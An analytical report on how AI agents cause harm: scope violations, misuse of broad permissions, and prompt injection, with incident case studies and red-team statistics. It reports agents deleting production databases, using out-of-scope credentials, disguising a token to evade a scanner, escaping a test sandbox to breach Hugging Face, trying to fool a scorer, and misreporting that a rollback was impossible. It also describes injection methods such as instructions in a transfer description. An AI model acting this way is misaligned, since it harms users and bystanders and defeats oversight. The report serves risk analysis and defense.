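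The agent then works around the obstacle, often by using a credential or setting that someone left within reach. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check, so the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. Broad permissions make such workarounds easy, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. An agent may also seek more access than the task needs. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode stopped it.

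Vague instructions make it easy for an agent to assume that the user has consented to an action. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that had been let through by the classifier that supervises the agent in auto mode. In most cases, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user might have said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code) without mentioning a forced push, which can overwrite the code's history. Or the user might have approved one similar action earlier. These were the classifier's errors, but the agent plausibly makes the same error first, because both are language models reading the same request.

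An agent can also exceed its scope by following instructions that didn't come from its user. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Contributors are asked to post their results on GitHub, and the model followed that instruction instead. It treated text it read during the task as an order from its user. Prompt injection relies on the same error, but in this case no attacker wrote the text.

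The last step is an irreversible act. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cited the method. Deletion is the more familiar example, although the damage depends as much on the backups as on the agent.

### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

Anthropic distinguishes overeager actions from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what it was authorized to do, while a mistaken agent may, for instance, take a shared resource for a test copy. One test is whether the action would have been acceptable if everything the agent believed had been true. Deleting a branch that the agent wrongly believes is its own is therefore an honest mistake. Using a token that someone issued for another job is overeager, even if the agent correctly expects no damage.

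METR (2026) makes a similar distinction in a chart of agent incidents. One axis, which it calls overreach, measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. An honest mistake would score zero on this axis, however much damage it caused.

An example from OpenAI's long-running model would score high. While working on a problem, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that graded them. A scanner spotted a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

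Many cases combine a mistake with overeagerness. In one from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, so a wrong pick would be a mistake about the target, but the agent was also overeager because it guessed when it could have asked. Similarly, Anthropic attributes the deletion of the remote branches to a misinterpreted instruction and, in the same passage, counts it as overeager behaviour.

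The two problems need different remedies. Better information prevents mistakes. For example, auto mode's classifier is now given information about whether a folder contains unsaved changes before it judges a command that would discard them. But that information would not stop an agent that has identified a resource as somebody else's and uses it anyway. In the count by Wang, Alam and colleagues, wrong targets caused more harmful incidents than overreached goals and broken rules combined, so a developer who addressed only the last two would neglect the larger group.

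### Replit, July 2025

The Replit deletion is an unusually clear breach because the user had forbidden the act in advance. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent and posted publicly about the episode as it unfolded. The agent could run commands on the live database because Replit did not then separate development from production by default. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, but the agent ran a destructive command and, by his account, wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

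The agent then told Lemkin that the platform could not restore the database. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked, so accounts that end with the deletion overstate the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development and production databases automatically.

When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. This may not be accurate, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, and the same agent had just been wrong about the rollback. If true, it would fit the pattern of an agent meeting an obstacle and responding drastically. Whatever its motive, the agent exceeded its scope by deleting the database when it had been told to change nothing.

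### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which was hosted by Railway. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two fullest accounts are a post by PocketOS's founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*) and Railway's reply on its blog (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

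The accounts agree that the agent found a Railway token stored on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. According to Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and nothing warned the company that it could also delete stored data. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but he concedes that its setup process didn't make clear which one to pick and that the easiest option produced the broadest token. The Daily WTF also blames PocketOS for storing the token where it did.

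Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. According to Abdelwahab, it decided that deleting the volume was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. It is less clear whether the agent knew the volume was live. Abdelwahab says agents often misunderstand the difference between production and staging, which is a rehearsal copy of a system. If this agent thought it was deleting a rehearsal copy, it chose the target by honest mistake, but its use of the domain token was still out of scope. The written confession in Crane's title is weak evidence either way, for the same reason as the Replit agent's talk of panic.

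The main dispute was about the data loss. Crane reported that the agent had deleted the database and all the backups stored with it in a single request, leaving a three-month-old copy as the latest he could recover. According to Abdelwahab's later and more complete account, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

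The actual harm was therefore an outage. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, during which some of PocketOS's customers effectively could not do business. Railway's dashboard had always allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. The older route that the agent used had no such delay, but Railway has since added one.

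Both databases survived because the hosting company could restore them, which neither user knew at the time. The same commands at a company without backups would have done far more damage. Any average loss calculated from past deletions therefore depends partly on how well hosting companies keep backups, and it could rise sharply even if agents behaved no differently.

### What developers' own logs can show

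Individual cases can't be used to estimate how often agents exceed their scope. Developers' logs are better evidence because they include the sessions in which nothing went wrong. In March 2026, OpenAI published results from five months of monitoring the coding agents its staff use. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read tens of millions of trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent saw, wrote and did. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, and many came from people deliberately testing the system.

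OpenAI concluded that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions to reach a goal the user had set, especially when the request inadvertently encouraged it. It reported that models had disguised commands to get past monitors and tried to upload files to the public internet. It found no sign of motives beyond the task.

An alert rate can overstate the failure rate because it includes deliberate tests, or understate it because the monitor misses some violations. OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor missed little was that it had flagged everything employees reported independently. This is weak evidence, since employees report only what they notice. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July, and METR estimated that the monitoring covered roughly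 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

The March figures were also soon out of date. The long-running model behaved badly enough in limited internal use that OpenAI paused staff access, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can suspend it before restoring access. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It rated all the misses as low in severity. In one, the model started exploring other machines belonging to its user, and tried to enter some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out, so the low rating partly reflects luck.

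### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Anthropic has published a comparison based on customers' real work. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm, where 0 was overwriting a scratch file, 7 was deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible damage across a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

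The second scale separates scope violations from harm that the user ordered. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how many sessions the pipeline examined or flagged. If the pipeline flagged one in 1,000 manually approved sessions (an invented figure), 6.3% of those would be 63 sessions with production-level harm per million, compared with 63,000 if the 6.3% applied to all manually approved sessions.

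The missing flagging rate also affects the comparison between the two modes. Suppose the pipeline flagged one manual session in 1,000 but three auto mode sessions in 1,000. The overall rates would then be 6.3 harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 7.2 in auto mode, which reverses the order. This happens whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Nothing suggests that it does, and manual approval may well let a lot of harm through, since users approve 97% of prompts. But people who choose auto mode may also give their agents different work, and Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The figures support the claim that serious, unrequested harm occurs in customers' sessions in both modes, but they are weaker evidence that auto mode is safer, and they can't be used to calculate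 a rate per session.

Outsiders have had little chance to check Anthropic's monitoring. In October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

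Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though they state that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. They were reviewing the risk of catastrophic misalignment rather than scope violations such as deleted branches, but both kinds of finding depend on the company noticing what its agents do, so the same doubt applies to any low count of scope violations in Anthropic's logs.

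### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most severe scope violation on record occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, without internet access. The main participant was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

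The problem had been growing for two months. The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on a shared internal service during training, and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
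| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrative control of that service and overloaded it | An alert on 27 June; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | | A second alert; OpenAI removed the agents' access, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | |
| 10 to 13 July | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials and entered its production systems | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July |
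| 19 July | Gained administrative control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert; OpenAI connected the two intrusions on 20 July |

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, which The Decoder cites. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and obtained credentials for the company's internal systems, including its messaging platform. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied private test data, some of it into public datasets. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached production. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first public statement that the agents also used four accounts on four other services.

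In this case, unlike the two database cases, the main loss was confidentiality, which no backup can restore. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products, but it shut down the research model, rebuilt compromised systems and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

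### Why the agents went so far

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything.

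They kept going because they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first explained the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

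About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One described attacking a third party with a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated to harm real infrastructure, then treated a fellow agent's message to go ahead as authorisation. This is an extreme case of inferring consent, since the fellow agent had no authority to give it. A few agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

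OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 that joined the attack were at most about 7% of the total. But the agents influenced one another. One set up the board, another found the credentials, and hundreds followed. If no agent had posted the first message, the count might have been close to zero, so the percentage can't predict how often an agent working alone would do the same.

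Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They analysed these largely with AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Their agreement with the company excluded how well its safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended, so the account of which systems the agents under study reached comes mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

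### Whether a test run counts as deployment

There is a good argument for leaving this intrusion out of any ranking of deployment failures. The agents were assigned to attack software, and they ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that customers get. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, and some agents could use far more reasoning effort than any product offers. When OpenAI later reran the test with its production instructions and harness, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level in preliminary experiments. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tried on.

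Those results come from OpenAI's own reconstruction, made after it knew what to look for. The argument also assumes that deployed agents always run with safeguards, but people turn them off. A quarter of Claude Code sessions begin without permission prompts. OpenAI used monitors to read agents' reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

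The agents also had real access. They started with working credentials for an internal service that was connected to the internet. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in what OpenAI called an evaluation, and its data was actually exposed. The long-running model had shown the same persistence during ordinary internal use, though with much milder results.

The intrusion therefore belongs in any list of realised harm and in any estimate of the worst single loss, because it harmed a bystander. A rate per ordinary session should exclude it, because 700 agents working on hacking puzzles without the usual safeguards would dominate the figure. A company that runs agents with normal protections should expect a far lower frequency than OpenAI saw in July, but it has no strong reason to assume that the worst possible damage would be smaller.

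Other tests have produced similar harm. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Only a model's reasoning could show whether it had honestly mistaken a real target for a simulated one, or had noticed signs of a real company and knowingly exceeded its scope by continuing.

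In another case, the agent was intentionally given internet access. In a hacking test with the usual cyber safeguards off, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

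Anthropic's search for more cases shows how easily a developer can miss them in its own records. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and overlooked a set that turned out to have internet access, including the January case. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low failure rate, because the search deliberately included huge numbers of transcripts from tests and training runs whether or not the agent could reach a real system.

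## Misuse within granted permissions

Misuse within granted permissions is harm an agent causes without bypassing a barrier or exceeding its instructions. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to delete a database she believes is a test copy, but it is the live one. The agent's credentials allow the deletion, and it deletes the database as instructed.

Access controls are little help here because they check whether a person has permission to take an action, and in these cases the person does. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that verifies who sent each message and checks every tool call against a policy the agent can't read or change. The gateway stopped every attack in a test of 15 models, but its stated scope excludes destructive actions by an authorised owner who has permission to take them.

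Misuse within granted permissions covers both careless and hostile use. In careless use, nobody intends harm, but the agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely. In hostile use, a person who controls an agent uses it to harm others. That person may be an employee with access to the company's agent or an attacker running their own.

### Careless use

An agent can run up a ruinous bill through calls that its user authorised, none of which is improper alone. For example, a user tells an agent to work with a paid service, and the agent calls it over and over in a loop. Halamish and Tokarev write that every case of financial harm in their collection involved an agent with no spending limit and nothing to break the loop, and they give $47,000 as an example of the cost.

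It is hard to tell how common careless use is. Harm that the user explicitly requested belongs under this heading, but Anthropic's review of flagged Claude Code sessions includes no figure for it.

The share of misuse among the incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected depends on how one reads the requests. It is clearer in Agents of Chaos, a red-team study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email, chat and shell access. Kodathala finds that in seven of the study's 11 cases the agent did something no authorised person had requested, so at most four could be misuse. But the researchers were trying to mislead the agents, so one would expect few cases of honest users giving bad orders.

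### The AWS outage

In mid-December 2025, an outage in mainland China affected Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

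Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that no customers had asked about the interruption. The rebuttal does not give the length of the interruption or describe what Kiro did, so both details depend on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

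Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". According to The Decoder, several employees had confirmed a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, so Amazon was disputing which part of the company it affected.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, since the agent's role was too broad and the agent also chose a drastic repair. Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes, according to an article from The Verge reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Report 7105* (2026), but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't tell us how likely an engineer would have been to delete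 the environment.

Kiro apparently did not bypass any access controls, because its role let it skip the usual sign-off. It is less clear whether the instruction covered the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. If a request for a repair covers rebuilding a faulty environment, the outage was misuse within granted permissions. Kiro exceeded its scope if the deletion needed an explicit order, since nobody had given one.

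An AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. Presumably, either someone approved the rebuild, which would make this a clear case of misuse, or someone had turned the requests off. Amazon doesn't specify which in its statement. Its remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, would help in either case.

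### The exchange transfer

Halamish and Tokarev describe a smaller case in which the instruction was much more specific. In a complaint posted on GitHub, a Claude Code user said they had asked the agent to close one position, a trade in a cryptocurrency called ARIA, on the Bitget exchange. The agent wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT, a token pegged to the US dollar, from the user's spot wallet to their futures wallet. That was nearly the whole available balance, and the user had not approved the transfer.

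The exchange accepted the transfer, so the agent had the permission it needed. On a strict reading of the user's instruction, the agent exceeded its scope, because the user had mentioned one position and no transfer. On a generous reading, the instruction also covered any transfer needed to close the position, since closing it might require some money in the futures wallet. But the agent moved almost everything the user had, so it exceeded its scope on this reading too, unless closing the position required that much.

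It is also unclear whether the transfer did any harm, since the money stayed in the user's own accounts. Funds in a futures wallet can serve as collateral for open trades, so the user could have lost them if the market had moved against those trades, but Halamish and Tokarev don't mention such a loss. A transfer that the user could reverse may not count as realised harm.

In February 2026, a trading bot misinterpreted a social media user's request for a small donation and sent that person everything it held, according to OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). Nobody can reverse such a transfer. If the bot's owner had allowed it to give money away, a donation was within its scope and only the amount was wrong, but if the owner had told it only to trade, any donation exceeded its scope.

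The donation would count as prompt injection if the plea had been a trick. That label better fits an incident listed in the AI Incident Database's *Cryptocurrency wallets*, in which an X user reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a bot linked to the Grok chatbot transfer $200,000 in tokens. The use of code suggests a trick, because an honest request for money would not need it.

### People who turn agents against others

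The best-known case of hostile use is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Claude Code*, a group linked to the Chinese state, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, jailbroke Claude Code, bypassing its safety rules. Kodathala relays an estimate that agents carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, which had roughly 30 targets. Kodathala calls these agents hijacked, but according to the database, the group itself was running Claude Code.

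The group was the agent's principal and had authorised the break-ins. But the victims hadn't granted any permissions, and the agent had to get past their defences, so the campaign fits the definition only from the operator's side. A company can't prevent such an attack by restricting its own agents. The campaign belongs in a count of harm done with agents, but it is little help in predicting which failure a company should expect from the agents it deploys. An employee who uses the company's agent for sabotage fits the definition much better.

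Developers have first-hand evidence of hostile use because they can see what attackers ask their models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) draw on a year of Anthropic's investigations and classify the attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They argue that their results challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous the attacker is. Their evidence covers only the attackers Anthropic investigated, and developers have no logs of people who run freely downloadable models on their own hardware.

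Guru and colleagues also gave some of their results to Verizon for its annual Data Breach Investigations Report, which draws on much broader data. The 2026 edition covers 31,000 security incidents, including 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Verdict. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw and that employees' use of unapproved AI tools had tripled to 45%.

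Neither figure is the share of breaches in which someone misused an agent. The 31% includes attacks made without any AI, and the 45% measures use rather than harm. An employee who pastes a customer list into an unapproved chatbot may leak data, but hasn't used an agent to attack anyone. According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, the report also describes criminals using generative AI for reconnaissance, phishing, vulnerability research and malware, but a chatbot can assist with all of these without acting as an agent.

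The incident collections don't show what share of failures comes from hostile use either. In the Agent Incident Registry, hostile use could account for anywhere from very few to 54% of the 81 cases in which a generative agent did real damage. The counts by Wang, Alam and colleagues and by Halamish and Tokarev exclude cases with malicious owners.

### The Binance theft

The largest loss that might count as misuse within granted permissions is the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The theft affected about $6.34 billion in digital assets, of which $2.85 billion was later frozen or intercepted, according to the AI Incident Database. The FBI attributed the attack to North Korean hackers.

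In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, Landymore (2026) recounts the company's own investigation. In June an employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded tampered software. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets. Posing as recruiters, they persuaded another engineer to download an interview assignment that contained malicious code. In October they used that engineer's machine to exploit an internal AI tool, which gave them control of more developers' workstations. They then used stolen credentials to reach the system that signs transfers.

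Landymore's headline overstates how much employees' "vibe coding" (writing software by prompting an AI) was to blame. The coding tool was only the bait in the first attack, and the attackers gained lasting access through the fake job interview.

Binance has not disclosed how the attackers exploited the internal tool. If they gave it orders through the engineer's account, this was hostile use under a stolen identity, because the orders appeared to come from someone with the right to give them. If they planted text for the tool to read, it was prompt injection. If they exploited an ordinary software bug, it was neither. The attackers were already inside the network and might have reached the wallets another way, so it would be wrong to blame the AI tool for the whole loss. But doing so would make this one event dominate a ranking by worst single loss, and very likely a ranking by expected loss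 too.

### Why excess permission is common

People often give agents more access than a task needs because they can't predict which steps the task will involve. They notice when a permission is too narrow because the work stops, but they don't notice one that is too broad until something goes wrong. Narrow rules also block legitimate work. In a banking test, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven tool calls that attackers had induced, but also blocked a legitimate first-time payment.

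Many agents receive their operator's access, as Kiro did. Halamish and Tokarev describe agents with standing, shared or elevated permissions as the most common dangerous design. Service providers can add to the problem by making the broadest credential the easiest to create, as Railway did in the PocketOS case.

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Such a rule can be narrow, for example allowing only the command that runs a project's tests. But Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any use of an interpreter such as Python or Node. An agent can write a Python program to delete files or send data elsewhere, so allowing any use of an interpreter permits almost as much as allowing any shell command.

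Anthropic does not make clear what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had effectively switched off the check on shell commands. If they are shares of the users who wrote rules, just under half had done so, or about 24% of all active users. The share of users with handwritten rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

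Rules are only one way to avoid permission prompts. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed, and Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

These figures describe settings, and loose settings aren't always dangerous. A session without permission prompts may be safe on a disposable machine with no valuable credentials, but Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions ran on such machines. The figures also predate August 2026, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, but the rule applies again when the user switches to another mode.

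### The argument from over-permissioning

If excess permission is so widespread, it is arguably the dominant failure, because all the others depend on it. An overeager agent can delete a live database only if its credentials give it access to that database. An injected instruction does nothing if the agent can't carry it out. A leak requires access to the data and a way to send it out, and errors compound only if the agent has the authority to act on each mistake. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, similarly says in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that access to data, tools and identities can greatly increase the damage from a mistake.

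Amazon's explanations of its outages support this view. When the press later reported outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. It attributed that incident to systems that let an engineering team's error have "broader impact than it should have".

Ordinary computer security also provides some evidence. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 83% of privilege escalation incidents, in which an intruder gains additional access, did not involve exploiting a software vulnerability. CIS, which publishes standards for configuring systems securely, concludes that attackers often rely on misconfiguration, excessive permissions and credential abuse. The figure isn't specific to agents, and it doesn't separate excessive permissions from the other two causes.

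The main objection is that a condition shared by every failure can't be used to rank them. At the invented company from the discussion of expected loss, for example, one deleted database accounts for $80,000 of the monthly accident losses. The table shows what different restrictions might do, assuming the company's five successful injections steal data and four of them send it to an outside address.

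| Change in permissions | Accidents, per month | Injections, per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Narrower access halves every loss | $50,000 | $125,000 |
| Agents can no longer delete databases | $20,000 | $250,000 |
| Agents can no longer send data to outside addresses | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Halving every loss saves the company $175,000 a month, but injection still costs two and a half times as much as accidents. The order changes only in the last row, where the company removes a single permission that most injections need. The company still has to know which failures cost it most to decide which permission to remove first.

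The argument also implies that all permission is excess permission. The engineer who deleted the wrong database may well have needed the right to delete databases, in which case limiting her agent to the access her job required would not have prevented the mistake. Halamish and Tokarev put 59 of their 188 cases in the category for access-control failures. If every harmful use of access counted as over-permissioning, nearly all 188 would belong there, and the category would no longer distinguish between cases.

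In hindsight, the permission behind an accident nearly always looks excessive, because withholding some permission would have prevented almost any harmful action. A fairer test would judge whether an agent's access suited its task before anyone knew the outcome, then compare losses between agents given broad and narrow access for the same work. Anthropic's usage figures don't allow that comparison, because they measure how many people loosened their settings but not how much harm followed.

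## Prompt injection and what red-team tests measure

Broad permissions are more dangerous when outsiders can influence how an agent uses them. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test their security company, Blue41, ran on the digital bank's app. They found that an attacker could send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the app's assistant for recent transactions, it would read the description and could then present a personalised phishing message. The attacker needed no malware and no access to the customer's phone.

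Ordinary banking software only stores and displays a description, so the text can't change what the program does. A language model receives the description in the same stream of tokens as the bank's instructions and the customer's question, with nothing that reliably separates them. Developers train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, but this only makes a model less likely to follow them. Tests of prompt injection therefore produce percentages rather than the yes or no that a file permission test gives.

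### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker's text arrives as the user's message. The attacker may be the user, or may trick the user into entering the text, as in the test in which an Anthropic employee's cloud credentials were stolen. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in something the agent reads while it works, such as an email, a web page or the description of a bank transfer.

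Direct injection is hard for a model to recognise because it comes from the person whose orders the model is supposed to follow. Indirect injection lets an attacker reach many more victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. The attacker doesn't need accounts on the victims' systems, or even to know who the victims are.

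An injection does harm only if the agent reads the text, acts on it and has permission to carry out the action, and if no approval prompt, classifier or sandbox stops it. For theft, the programmer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" in which the agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world (summarised by Help Net Security). Sabotage does not require all three. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which text in a marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The user could miss the deadline even though no data has left the mailbox.

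### How a red-team figure is made

A red team attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. The deadline email comes from a public contest run by Gray Swan, a security company, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Each of its 41 scenarios specified a harmless task for the agent, a place where the attacker's text would go, a harmful action to induce and the conditions for success. Participants saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which tool call they had to trigger. They could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the text before submitting it for judging.

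In most scenarios, an attack had to satisfy two judges. The first, a program, checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The second scored the agent's final message, mainly on whether it hid what had happened.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is 3.2% per attempt, which is how the published rates are calculated, but 12.8% per submission.

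The success criterion matters about as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final message passed the second judge in only about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the final message passed in about 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of all attempts. The higher figures are the better measure of destruction, because a deleted file is lost whether or not the agent mentions deleting it.

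Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because real attackers seldom see the conversation or know which tools the agent has. But the bound applies only to concealed attacks and excludes attackers who can respond to the agent over several turns.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The contest attacks were adaptive, because participants changed them in response to what the agent did. A fixed test replays a set of attacks, which is cheaper and easier to repeat. Dziemian and colleagues also ran a fixed test, replaying 2,679 successful contest attacks against every model. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model. These rates are much higher than in the contest because every attack in the set had already worked against at least one model.

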